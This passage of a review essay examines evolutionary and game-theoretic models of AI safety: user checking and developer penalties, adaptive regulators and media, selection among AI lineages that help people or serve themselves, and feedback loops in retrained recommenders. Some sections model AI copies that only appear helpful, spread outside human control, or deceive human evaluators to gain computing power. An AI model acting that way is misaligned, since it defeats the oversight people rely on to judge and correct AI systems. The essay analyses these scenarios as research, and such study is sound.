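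They conclude that safe AI requires a sufficient penalty and a cost of checking low enough for users to check at least occasionally. However, their condition for the safe regime to be stable doesn't include the cost of checking. If the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, a developer whose AI users adopt does better by being safe, even if none of those users ever checks.

Checking still matters for reaching that regime. With a penalty of 1, the first and third regimes are both stable if unsafe AI harms users, so which one the population reaches depends on where it starts. If users either always or never adopt, safe design earns more than unsafe design only when over half of them adopt. If the adopters use tit-for-tat, the threshold falls to 14 per cent. A population that mostly refuses AI may therefore need some careful users to make safe design profitable at first, but could later do without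 them.

The model applies the penalty in every round in which someone adopts unsafe AI, whether or not the user notices. In practice, this would be an expected penalty, equal to the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. A regulator who caught one violation in ten would need a fine above 5 to outweigh a safety cost of 0.5.

### Chance and trial-and-error learning

Bashir and colleagues also modelled finite populations of 100 users and 100 developers, who followed the Fermi rule with β = 0.1 and rarely tried new strategies. Trust after checking and distrust after checking were the most common user strategies up to a checking cost of about 0.2. Including these two strategies increased adoption at every checking cost tested, even when other strategies were more common.

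Random copying helps explain why checking survives here when its cost is low. Suppose every developer is safe, every user trusts after checking, and one user stops checking. If the cost of checking is 0.2, this user's strategy takes over with a probability of about 1.5 per cent, not much more than the 1 per cent expected by chance alone. If the cost is 1, the probability is 4.7 per cent.

A third version replaces imitation with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Users and developers usually pick their best-scoring strategy but occasionally try one at random. When they chose at random 1 per cent of the time and checking had a cost of 1, enough users still checked before trusting to keep developers from turning unsafe. Adoption and safety collapsed only at a cost of 2. When random choices rose to 10 per cent, 56 per cent of developers were still safe even at a cost of 2. Faster learning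 made things worse, because users gave up checking sooner.

Bashir and colleagues attribute this resilience to the coexistence of several user strategies. If users choose a strategy at random 10 per cent of the time, at least 6 per cent are using one of the three checking strategies at any moment. This is over half of the 11 per cent needed to make safety profitable.

Under all three methods, a high cost of checking leads to unsafe AI when penalties are weak. The threshold differs between methods, with a cost of 1 causing collapse under the replicator equation but not under the first Q-learning setting. The exact thresholds are therefore of little use as predictions without evidence about how users and companies learn.

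### Errors in the printed conditions

Bashir and colleagues list eleven conditions under which one strategy is "risk-dominant" over another, meaning that it is more likely to replace the other than the reverse. Users play only against developers, so with the developers' behaviour fixed, the strategy with the higher payoff should be risk-dominant. The five conditions for developers agree with the payoffs, but five of the six for users do not:

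- The condition for moving from always adopting to never adopting a safe system is that safe AI benefits users. This is the wrong way round.
- The condition for the same move with an unsafe system is that unsafe AI benefits users, which is also reversed.
- The condition for moving from always adopting to tit-for-tat with an unsafe system has its inequality reversed. Tit-for-tat does better when checking costs less than 0.72, not more.
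- The conditions for moving from tit-for-tat to trust after checking, and from tit-for-tat to distrust after checking, include the developer's safety cost, which doesn't affect a user's payoff.

The last error could mislead readers about why trust disappears. With the standard values, the printed condition implies that trust after checking beats tit-for-tat only if a check costs less than about 0.18. Under the model's payoffs, when developers are safe, it beats tit-for-tat at any positive cost, and by a larger margin as the cost rises. When the cost is high, trust after checking competes instead with not checking at all. The errors don't affect the three stability conditions above, which follow from the payoff table.

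### Developers who cheat once users trust them

Trust after checking comes from *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020). This earlier model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both sides choose from the same strategies. The 2026 model leaves out one of them, which is to cooperate until the partner has probably stopped checking closely and then defect.

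With b = 2, c = 1 and an average of 50 rounds, a trusting cooperator checks a cooperative partner only about 15 times. Trusting cooperation was the most common strategy when each check reduced a player's payoff by between 0 and about 0.3, although tit-for-tat did about equally well when the reduction was 0. When the reduction was large, players mostly defected from the start.

Trusting strategies usually increased cooperation, but they reduced it when checking lowered a player's payoff only slightly and trusting players hardly ever checked. Cheats then exploited the trusting players, whereas tit-for-tat players would have noticed the cheating. Cheats also did very well when interactions were short and the stakes were very high. A moderate amount of checking was best for the trusting player, because frequent checks lowered the player's payoff too much, while rare checks let a cheat continue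 for longer.

Similar cheating would make safe AI more fragile in Bashir and colleagues' model. A developer who is safe for three rounds, then turns unsafe and loses the user at the first check, earns about 2.4 per round with a user who trusts after checking. That is less than the 3.5 from staying safe but far more than the 0.39 from being unsafe throughout. With a user who never checks, the same developer earns 3.78. If all other users trust after checking, this developer earns more than a safe one once about 80 per cent of users never check. For a developer who is unsafe from the start, the threshold is 89 per cent. If trusting users check only one round in ten, the 80 per cent threshold falls to about 60 per cent.

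A company can change a product after people have come to rely on it, but a model in which each developer makes only one safety choice cannot represent that.

Some changes for the worse are accidents. Perret and colleagues added mistakes to the repeated game and found that trusting players can do better than tit-for-tat players, because they overlook mistakes in rounds they don't check. Between two tit-for-tat players, a single mistake ends mutual cooperation. So checking less can help even apart from the effort it saves, provided that most failures are accidental.

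### When regulators adapt too

Bashir and colleagues treat the penalty as fixed, but regulators have to enforce it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) includes regulators as a third adapting population in a one-round game. Users choose whether to adopt AI, developers choose whether to comply with safety rules, and regulators choose whether to pay to enforce those rules.

In the basic model, regulators receive funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not they enforce the rules. Enforcement only costs them money, so they stop enforcing, and harsher penalties make no difference because nobody imposes them.

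Alalawi and colleagues then reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. In their example, enforcement costs 0.5 and each catch brings a net reward of 1.5. If all users adopt, regulators gain from enforcing when more than a third of developers are unsafe. Safety costs developers 0.5 and the penalty for being caught unsafe is 1.5, so developers do better by being safe when more than a third of regulators enforce. This can produce another cycle, in which regulators lose their reward once developers comply, so they enforce less and developers become unsafe again.

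The second remedy is conditional trust. Users know each regulator's reputation and adopt AI only under regulators who enforce the rules. A regulator who stops enforcing then loses the funding that comes with adoption, which is 4 in the example. If more than an eighth of users adopt on these terms, enforcement at a cost of 0.5 benefits the regulator even when every developer complies, which breaks the cycle. If enforcement costs 5, more than the funding, safe development and adoption no longer become established. Conditional trust can then even harm users who would have benefited from AI despite its flaws.

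The optimistic result depends on which user strategies the model includes. Users in this model either never adopt or adopt conditionally, and conditional users learn regulators' reputations without effort. The model leaves out users who adopt without checking, the group that undermines safety in the model of Bashir and colleagues. If these users were included and looking up a reputation took any effort, they would do better than conditional users whenever all regulators enforced the rules, and the cycle could return.

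*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth population, commentators such as journalists, who can supply the information by investigating either developers or regulators. A commentator gains b for a correct recommendation and loses w in reputation for a wrong one. If guessing is wrong with probability p and users follow the advice, a commentator does better by investigating than by guessing when the investigation costs less than p(b + w). Commentators therefore investigate on users' behalf only if users follow their advice and wrong advice damages a commentator's reputation.

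### Imperfect checks, copying companies and unequal products

In the model of Bashir and colleagues, a check always gives the right answer. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), users can instead pay for a media report that has probability q of correctly identifying whether a developer is safe. If everyone follows these reports, a safe developer gains a customer with probability q, and an unsafe developer does so with probability 1 − q. If a developer gains 0.4 from a customer and safety costs 0.1, being safe pays more only when q is above 0.625.

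With reports that were 90 per cent accurate, users and developers often went through the same cycle of checking, blind adoption and exploitation. But 38.6 per cent of about 1.2 million starting mixes of strategies ended in unsafe AI that nobody adopted. With a higher safety cost and cheaper reports, a population kept cycling if half its developers were safe at the start, but collapsed if only 45 per cent were. Finite populations could recover from collapse because users and developers occasionally tried other strategies. The cycle therefore doesn't depend on perfect information, but poor information narrows the range of conditions in which developers build safe AI.

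Imitation is a less plausible assumption for companies than for users. A few large companies make the most capable AI systems, and they can't easily see how much their rivals spend on safety or what it earns them. Companies can also plan, so one that expects users to start checking again if it becomes careless might keep its systems safe when an imitator would not. Q-learning removes the need to observe rivals, but it doesn't include planning.

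Users in these models also cannot leave an unsafe developer for a safe one, a limitation Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge in their own model. If users could switch, and could tell which developers were safe, safe developers would gain the customers that unsafe ones lost, which would strengthen selection for safety.

Bashir and colleagues' most optimistic assumption is probably that an unsafe system is never more useful to its user than a safe one. A company that spends less on safety may release a better product sooner, and much of the harm may affect people other than the user. If an unsafe system gave its user a payoff of 5 instead of 4, the user would have no selfish reason to avoid it, and only the penalty would favour safe design.

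*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a choice between two AI systems. One seeks its user's approval, while the other audits each request for harm to the user and the community and is less useful to the individual. Users gradually learn about the harm from one another. Under certain assumptions about how readily they respond, the audited system takes over, but only if its adoption passes a critical level before the community's shared resources run out. Users then don't go back, even if the audit turns out to measure the wrong harms. Users who keep checking developers could still miss this problem if they relied on the same audit.

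## A growth model of AI systems that depend on human help

In these models, users influence developers by adopting or refusing AI, but the numbers of people and AI systems are fixed. Lo and Zhao let both populations grow or shrink. In their model, a design spreads if its lineage, such as a model family and its successors, ends up with more running copies than rival lineages.

Rivals share the wider benefits of a helpful lineage without the burden of helping, so selection can favour helping only if the helpful lineage gets something its rivals don't. In the model, the main candidate is human help after a failure, since people may restore the systems that were useful to them and leave others switched off.

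### Why selection can favour a mixture

The model extends one that Brennan and Lo published in 2011. In that earlier model, each individual inherits a probability of taking one of two actions, and all individuals in a generation face the same conditions.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a simple example in which copies of an AI agent choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards completing the task in 80 per cent of generations and following the rule in the other 20 per cent. Only copies that took the rewarded action reproduce.

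Suppose each successful copy leaves two successors. A lineage whose copies all choose the task doubles every generation until the first generation that rewards conduct, when it dies out. This happens after five generations on average. If 80 per cent of a lineage's copies choose the task, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.6 in some generations and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in others. Its long-run growth factor is

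1.6^0.8 × 0.4^0.2 ≈ 1.21,

or 21 per cent per generation. With a 90/10 split, growth is only 16 per cent. The best split matches how often the environment rewards each action, a pattern called probability matching.

An individual copy in the 80/20 lineage succeeds only 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a copy that always chooses the task. The mixed lineage does better only because all copies face the same conditions. If each copy's risk were independent, a lineage that always chose the task would grow by a steady 60 per cent per generation, and the mixed lineage by 36 per cent.

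Growth compounds from one generation to the next, so the model measures it by the average logarithm of the growth factor. Selection favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm, even if another lineage has more offspring per copy on average.

### Offspring before and after a failure

Lo and Zhao apply this to AI systems that share weights, hardware or power supplies and can therefore fail together. They cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026.

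In each AI generation, which is one cycle of training and deployment, a shared failure occurs with probability p. Each copy either helps people, which takes a fraction c of its resources, or is self-directed and spends everything on replication. The lineage's inherited trait is f, the share of copies that help. (Lo and Zhao call these copies "aligned".)

In the simplest version, people offer only restoration after a failure. The table gives the average number of successors per copy.

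| Behaviour of the copy | After a shared failure | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people | s × h_H + h_A | m(1 − c) |
| Self-directed | (1 − s) × h_H + h_A | m |

Here m is the number of successors a self-directed copy can finance in normal times. A copy that people restore gets h_H successors from their help, and every copy gets h_A from the lineage's own ability to recover. The targeting accuracy s is the probability that people restore a helpful copy, and they restore a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. At s = 0.5 they don't distinguish between the two, and at s = 1 they restore only helpful copies.

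### How much helping selection favours

Let r = 2s − 1, the difference between a helpful and a self-directed copy's chances of restoration. A lineage's long-run growth rate is then

p × log[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f × r × h_H] + (1 − p) × log[m(1 − c × f)].

The first part rises with f because more copies survive a failure. The second falls because helping takes resources in normal times. Selection favours the f at which a small increase adds as much to the first part as it takes from the second:

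p × r × h_H / [(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f × r × h_H] = (1 − p) × c / (1 − c × f).

Solving for f gives

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r,

or zero if the result is negative, and one if it is above one. Lo and Zhao call the three terms hedge, leakage and substitution:

- The hedge is the value of helping as insurance. It grows with the probability of a failure and shrinks with the cost of helping.
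- Leakage comes from mistaken targeting. Self-directed copies get some human help without having paid for it.
- Substitution comes from the lineage's own ability to recover, which makes human help less valuable.

With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, the hedge is 0.20. The other terms reduce it as follows:

| Targeting accuracy | AI's own recovery capacity relative to people's | Leakage | Substitution | Favoured share of helpful copies |
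|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.054 | 0 | 0.146 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.054 | 0.109 | 0.037 |
| 0.95 | 0.134 | 0.054 | 0.146 | 0 |

An AI lineage can therefore lose the incentive to help people even when its own recovery capacity is only 13 per cent of theirs. With perfect targeting, the threshold is about 20 per cent. If the lineage cannot recover by itself, the favoured share still falls to zero once targeting accuracy drops to about 0.855.

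The first row of the table shows why the average number of successors is a poor guide to long-run growth. Suppose m = 1.5 and h_H = 1. In a lineage that never helps, each copy leaves 1.47 successors on average, slightly more than the 1.44 in a lineage with a helpful share of 0.20. But the lineage that never helps disappears at the first shared failure, while the mixed lineage grows by about 41 per cent per generation in the long run. A lineage whose copies always help grows by 34 per cent per generation, and after 100 generations it is about 170 times smaller than the mixed one.

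Dependence on people therefore gives AI systems a reason to help them, as Samuel Butler expected, but the effect is modest. In this example, four in five copies are self-directed even with perfect targeting and complete dependence.

### Rewards in normal times and Hamilton's rule

People can also reward AI systems when nothing has gone wrong, for example with money, data or hardware. In the full model, a copy that people reward gets extra successors worth a fraction B of the normal yield m. Targeting works as before, so a helpful copy gets the reward with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Selection favours a lineage in which every copy helps if

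r × B ≥ c.

This resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, by which selection favours helping a relative if relatedness times the relative's benefit exceeds the helper's loss. In the AI model, r takes the place of relatedness. Relatedness comes from ancestry, but people have to produce r by judging which AI systems helped.

In the worked example, with targeting of 0.95, a reward of about 11 per cent of the normal yield is enough to make full helpfulness the best policy. If the lineage cannot recover by itself, a reward of 5 per cent raises the favoured share from 0.146 to 0.31.

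Lo and Zhao present the hedge as their central result, but ordinary rewards seem more promising. Rewards work in every generation, and the condition for full helpfulness doesn't depend on how often AI systems fail. But they do depend on accurate targeting. If people give their money to whichever system is cheapest or most flattering, r could be close to zero however much they spend.

### How the incentive to help disappears

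Lineages might invest in their own recovery from failures. Helping takes 0.10 of a copy's resources and, with targeting of 0.95, adds 0.9 × h_H to its expected number of successors after a failure, or 9 × h_H per unit of resources. If investment in self-recovery yields more per unit, selection eliminates helping.

The switch is abrupt. If h_H = 1 and each unit of investment yields 10 units of recovery capacity, the lineage invests about 1.5 per cent of its normal resources in its own recovery after the switch. Before the switch, it insured itself by devoting almost the same amount to helping people, who now lose that benefit.

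A growing AI population can lose the incentive to help people without any new technology. If people have a fixed total capacity to restore AI systems, the help available per copy shrinks as copies multiply. If a lineage's own recovery capacity starts at 1 per cent of the human help available per copy, the favoured share is initially about 0.135 and reaches zero once the AI population has grown about thirteenfold. The loss is permanent if AI can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, later failures can shrink the AI population and make helping worthwhile again.

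This dilution seems plausible for replacement hardware or skilled staff time, but less so for software, because one repair to shared weights can fix every copy. Lo and Zhao assume such shared repairs later in their analysis.

The people who target their help may also disappear. Some people in the model find out which AI systems were helpful and direct their help to those, but finding out slows their own growth. The rest help at random. If the benefits of helpful AI reach everyone equally, those who target their help always grow more slowly, and selection eliminates them. AI lineages then gain nothing from being helpful either.

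Targeting can survive if part of the benefit reaches only the people who do it and enough people already do it. In the worked example, if people who target have an accuracy of 0.95 and the AI lineages can't recover by themselves, more than 79 per cent of people must target before selection favours any helping. Below that level, targeting doesn't benefit the people who do it, so it can't spread from a small minority.

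Free-riding is a real problem that also appears in Bashir and colleagues' model, where users stop checking AI that others have made safe. But Lo and Zhao make targeting hard to maintain by treating it as a trait that people inherit. A government could use taxes to pay specialists to evaluate AI systems, so that nobody would gain by avoiding the effort. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result.

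### Why some helpfulness may not be enough

Selection could favour some helping but too little for people to survive. To study this, Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows at the rate

g + E × [f × b₊ − (1 − f) × b₋].

Here g is the growth rate without AI. Helpful activity adds b₊ to human growth and self-directed activity subtracts b₋, each multiplied by exposure E, which increases with the amount of AI per person. If exposure can increase without limit, the share of helpful copies that people need is

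b₋/(b₊ + b₋).

If helpful activity does nine times as much good as self-directed activity does harm, the required share is 0.10. The earlier share of 0.146 would be enough, but 0.037 would not. If the good and the harm are equal, the required share is 0.50, which restoration alone cannot produce in the worked example.

The required targeting accuracy also rises. With a required share of 0.10 and no self-recovery, it is about 0.915, compared with 0.855 for any copies to help. Between these two accuracies, some copies still help, but once AI is abundant enough, their help no longer outweighs the harm from the rest.

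A low share doesn't always mean extinction. The model predicts extinction when AI can also outgrow the human population without human help. If AI lineages cannot recover by themselves, a shrinking human population makes each failure more damaging to them. The AI population then falls, its influence on people weakens, and the human population recovers. In one simulation, the two populations repeatedly rose and fell.

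When AI can recover by itself, chance can decide the outcome. In another set of simulations, a larger human population could restore more, which increased the favoured share of helpful copies. With a failure probability of 0.10, a cost of helping of 0.20 and a targeting accuracy of 0.98, the required share was 0.32. Lineages reached it only if human restoration capacity grew to about six times their own. The human population had to grow to this point before AI became abundant enough to make it decline.

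Two runs from the same start ended in opposite ways. In one, five shared failures during the first human generation slowed the growth of AI, and the favoured share passed 0.32 in time. In the other, with only one failure, AI grew faster and the human population declined towards zero. In 52 per cent of 1,000 random sequences of failures, the share passed the required level within ten human generations, after which both populations kept growing.

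This figure is not a forecast. Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming unlimited exposure and no self-recovery. With restoration alone, the favoured share was high enough for people in only 2.4 per cent of the combinations. Adding a normal-time reward worth 20 per cent of a copy's yield raised this to 36.4 per cent. Nobody has measured how often AI systems fail in the model's sense, so these percentages mainly reflect the assumed ranges. The increase from adding the reward is more informative because the other parameters' ranges stayed the same.

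### Penalties and what happens when they end

People don't have to rely on rewards and restoration while they still control which systems run. They can also restrict systems that they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao represent this as a penalty π, the fraction of its successors that a copy loses. They leave out shared failures and rewards, and assume that evaluators misjudge a fraction ε of both helpful and self-directed copies. Relative to a self-directed copy without penalties, the growth factors are:

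- Helpful copies: (1 − c)(1 − ε × π).
- Self-directed copies: 1 − (1 − ε)π.
- Copies that only appear helpful: 1 minus the cost of appearing so.
- Copies that spread outside human control: 1 minus the cost of doing so.

In the main example, helping reduces a copy's growth by 0.10, appearing helpful by 0.15, and spreading outside human control by 0.20, and evaluators are wrong 10 per cent of the time. Helpful copies grow fastest only if the penalty for being judged unhelpful is between about 0.12 and 0.56. If the penalty is weaker, self-directed copies grow faster. If it is stronger, it harms misjudged helpful copies so much that selection favours copies that only appear helpful.

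More accurate evaluation widens this range of penalties. If evaluators were wrong 5 per cent of the time, even the maximum penalty would favour helpful copies. But if appearing helpful cost only 0.11, no penalty would favour them at an error rate of 10 per cent. The example therefore supports accurate evaluation more strongly than it supports mild penalties.

Once penalties end, the population moves towards whatever share of helpfulness the remaining human responses favour. If people then help all AI systems equally, helpful lineages grow more slowly than self-directed ones and get no extra help in return. If helpfulness reduces growth by 0.05 per AI generation, and there are 50 AI generations per human generation, a fully helpful lineage's size relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8 per cent of its initial value within one human generation.

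The decline can also be so slow that someone who checked after 25 years could easily conclude that the good behaviour was permanent. In three simulations with more accurate targeting, the average helpful share was still at least 0.87 during the first human generation after penalties ended. The long-run shares were 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38, but populations typically took 12 to 45 human generations to approach them.

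People may also lose the ability to impose penalties if AI becomes very reliable. In a separate version of the model, people can maintain skills and institutions that work without AI. Doing so slows their reproduction in normal times but protects them when AI fails. As failures become rarer, selection favours less independence, which lowers the maximum penalty people can impose. In one example, independence reduces human reproduction by 30 per cent in normal times, helping puts AI at a disadvantage of 0.20, and fully independent people could impose a penalty of 0.50. The penalty is then strong enough only if the chance of an AI failure exceeds 12 per cent per human generation.

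### How well the result survives its assumptions

The hedge works only if copies in the same lineage act independently, so that some help while others don't. But copies with the same weights may all make the same choice, as parts of one coordinated system would. Lo and Zhao therefore study the opposite extreme, in which every copy in a lineage takes the same action in each generation. Selection then favours either always helping or never helping.

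This makes the conditions much harder to meet. In the worked example without self-recovery, targeting accuracy must be above about 0.994 for helping to win, rather than 0.855. With perfect targeting, the lineage's own recovery capacity must be below 0.6 per cent of people's, rather than 20 per cent. At an accuracy of 0.95, where the main model gives a helpful share of 0.146, a coordinated lineage never helps. With rewards, coordination makes no difference if r × B is at least c, because a helpful copy then does at least as well in normal generations and better after a failure.

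The favoured share also depends on the length of an AI generation, which Lo and Zhao put at between three months and a year. If a generation is half as long, the chance of a shared failure within it falls from 0.02 to about 0.01. If helping still takes a tenth of a copy's resources, the best possible share falls from 0.20 to 0.10. It stays at 0.20 only if helping also takes half as much of a copy's resources. Faster development could therefore weaken the incentive to help even if AI systems failed just as often per year.

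Selection may also be too slow to affect real AI development. Suppose the lineage with the favoured share starts at one hundredth the size of a fully self-directed one. By Lo and Zhao's formula, it needs at least 400 generations on average to catch up when the favoured share is 0.146. When the share is 0.037, it needs more than 12,000, or about 3,000 years if each generation lasts three months.

But developers can also redesign their systems, which could make adaptation much faster. A companion paper by Lo and Zhao, *Adapting the process of adaptation*, compares how fast evolution proceeds under ordinary Darwinian selection with how fast it proceeds when AI systems inherit what earlier ones learned or direct their own changes.

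The assumptions about human growth are probably the weakest part of the model. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI harms people. If it were merely useless to them, b₋ would be zero and the human population would keep growing even if no copy helped. The model also treats benefits to people as faster population growth, although birth rates tend to be lower in rich countries than in poor ones. These problems affect the predictions about human survival and the disappearance of targeting, but not the formula for the favoured share of helpful copies.

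### Mutual benefit without competing designs

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) models whether people and AI can coexist, without including competing lineages. It describes the relationship as mutualism, in which each side supplies something the other needs. The simulation tracks average human wellbeing, AI development, the strength of governance and the amount of conflict.

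In Chakraborty's simulations, 52.5 per cent of a grid of 1,225 starting points led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to domination by AI and 7 per cent to a state in which neither side benefited much. The similarity to Lo and Zhao's 52 per cent is a coincidence, since they varied the sequence of failures and kept the starting point the same. Coexistence in Chakraborty's simulations depended mostly on how developed AI was at the start. On an index of coexistence, the governed baseline scored 0.991, against 0.320 without governance and 0.352 with too much of it.

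Strong governance scores poorly partly because of how Chakraborty defines success. The index requires AI development to be high, so rules that hold AI back lower the score even when they prevent domination. The mathematical version also assumes that society always moves in the direction that most improves a measure of coexistence. This leaves out the main difficulty in Lo and Zhao's model, which is that people and AI lineages may each gain by undermining coexistence.

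Chakraborty also proves that there is a single stable equilibrium if self-regulation, governance and the penalties for conflict are strong enough relative to the mutual benefits, which can otherwise reinforce each other. This result cannot apply to the simulations, because they have three different outcomes. The model has no competing AI lineages, so it cannot predict which AI designs will spread.

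*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that human–AI mutualism is unstable when capabilities are unequal, and it distinguishes two kinds. Exchange mutualism would benefit both sides even if AI gave no weight to human interests, while care mutualism depends on AI giving them some weight. Lo and Zhao's model is about exchange, since its AI systems need not care about people. It supports part of the paper's argument, because a lineage that can recover by itself has less to gain from the exchange. The model doesn't address whether AI that cared about people would keep helping them, which is a question about training.

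### AI systems that design their successors

Lo and Zhao mostly ask which existing designs selection favours. In Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), AI systems produce the new designs themselves. People decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive, and this allocation is the system's fitness.

Harris represents the possible designs as an endless branching tree. A biological mutation is usually small and can be reversed, but an AI system may produce a successor very different from itself, and the process never returns to an earlier program. Long-run success depends on the lineage exponent, which measures how fast a program's descendants multiply over many generations. For example, a program with fitness 3 whose descendants all have fitness 1 soon falls behind a program with fitness 1 whose descendants all have fitness 2.

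Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, even if people choose perfectly consistently. If each program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is worse than the last, people have no alternative to select. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, whose descendants stay the same.

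In Harris's model, if a system can gain computing power both by being useful and by deceiving its human evaluators, and the two gains add up, selection favours systems that do both. This differs slightly from Lo and Zhao's penalty result, in which apparent helpfulness can replace real helpfulness. Here the most successful systems really are capable, so users may have little reason to suspect them.

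Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. This should reduce the reward for deceiving human judges. But Brennan and colleagues find that if a test environment rewards only completing the task, selection favours agents that always complete it, whatever rules they break. Such agents do well in the test and then fail once people also reward good conduct. An objective test helps only to the extent that it measures what people care about, and following rules is often harder to score than completing a task.

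### Learning what people reward

Brennan and colleagues consider whether agents could learn the right balance between tasks and rules from experience. They call this learning "socialization" when people supply the rewards. An agent tracks how often people reward each action in each kind of situation and adjusts its behaviour to match. If the agent instead gave the task and the rule fixed weights, and the task had any weight at all, a valuable enough task would outweigh the rule, even in situations where people never reward breaking it.

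With enough experience, the learning agent reaches the balance that selection favours, which isn't always what people would want. If they reward breaking a rule 5 per cent of the time, perhaps because they don't notice, the agent learns to break it 5 per cent of the time. Selection favours the mixture the agent learns only if all copies face the same verdict in each generation. In the earlier 80/20 example, the favoured share of copies that choose the task rises from 80 to 88 per cent if all copies share a verdict in half of the generations and each faces its own in the other half.

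Later training can undo what an agent has learned. Suppose an agent remembers 100 cases, and people rewarded good conduct in 80 of them. In an environment that rewards only the task, it needs 60 new cases before it chooses the task half the time. With 1,000 remembered cases in the same proportions, it needs 600. But if it remembers only the latest 100 cases, about 38 new ones are enough, however much experience it had before.

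A built-in prohibition avoids this problem because later experience cannot change it. It suits cases where one violation would be disastrous and people are confident about the rule. However, a mistaken prohibition would be equally hard to correct. Brennan and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks and found that both the training target and the memory of past cases affected what the networks learned. They don't claim that large language models learn the same way.

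## Models of the loop between human choices and retrained algorithms

Developers can retrain an AI system on data from its users, so the system can change in response to people even if it has no rivals. Computer scientists have mostly modelled this with recommender systems, which suggest videos, products or routes, and more recently with generative AI. Their models usually follow one system over time, so they leave out the competition between designs that drives change in the evolutionary models.

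*Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which users' choices become data, the data retrain the recommender, and the recommender influences the next choices. In 2017, for example, navigation apps sent drivers from congested highways through the small town of Leonia, New Jersey, and residents could not get out of their driveways. The drivers' choices also changed the travel times the apps used to make their next suggestions.

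Pedreschi and colleagues sort the outcomes of such loops by whether they affect individual users, items, the model or the whole system. At the system level, they name polarisation, echo chambers, inequality, concentration and segregation. They propose a new field, "Coevolution AI", which would combine AI research with complexity science and draw on the social sciences.

They also review a simulation by Ensign and colleagues in which a loop produces misleading evidence. A program sends police officers each day to the districts where it predicts the most crime. The officers record the crimes they find there, the new records make those districts appear to have more crime, and the program sends officers back. The simulated distribution of crime eventually becomes unrealistic compared with historical records.

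To study a real loop, researchers would need to know what a system recommended in each round, how users reacted and how the company retrained it. Companies rarely publish such data, so most work on the loop is mathematical or uses simulations.

### When repeated retraining settles

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model, the new data partly reflect the old model's decisions.

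Let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people produce once a company deploys that model. Each round of retraining chooses

θ_next = the settings with the lowest average loss on D(θ_now),

where the loss measures how bad the predictions are. A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

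ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most they can shift per unit of change in the model. The loss curves upwards around its minimum with a sharpness measured by γ, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

Suppose a model predicts one number, and the mean of the data is 1 plus half the last prediction. Under squared error loss, the best prediction is the mean. Starting from 0, the predictions are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2, with the remaining distance halving each time. Here γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds. If the mean were 1 plus 1.5 times the last prediction, the predictions would be 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on, growing without limit.

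Retraining can also make a model's predictions alternate forever. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, any prediction of at least one half makes the outcome 0, and any lower prediction makes it 1, so the retrained model predicts 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A traffic forecast could behave like this if every warning of a jam kept drivers away from the road.

The theory assumes that the data depend only on the model currently in use, so deploying the same model a year later would produce the same data. In the theory, people react to predictions but don't form habits or acquire new tastes.

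### Why a stable model may not be the best one

A forecaster can reduce its errors by influencing the event it predicts. In a version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues' paper, an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening if the forecast is 50 per cent, and each extra percentage point of forecast adds 0.2 points to that chance. Retraining settles at a forecast of 75 per cent, which exactly matches the event's chance of happening. A forecast of about 83 per cent is too high, since the event then happens only 77 per cent of the time, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because it makes the event more likely and therefore easier to predict.

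Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish between learning, which fits a model to the population, and steering, which changes the population. They connect steering with market power because a platform that many people depend on can steer them further.

Retraining can also fail to take advantage of an algorithm's influence on people. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the one with the highest loss. Suppose a platform can promote a new genre at any level from 0 to 1. Promotion costs half the square of its level, and each unit earns 0.75 times the current level, because exposure builds an audience. Full promotion therefore yields a profit of 0.25. But a system that treats the last return per unit as fixed each time it retrains cuts promotion from 1 to 0.75, then to 0.56, and eventually to zero. The profit disappears too,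 and the result would look like a lack of demand for the genre.

### Recommendations that change what people want

In several models, recommendations change people's tastes. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) assumes biased assimilation, where the effect of new content depends on what people already like. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), tastes move towards whatever the algorithm recommends while the algorithm also updates. Early recommendations have the largest effect, and the long-run result depends partly on whether the person or the algorithm changes faster.

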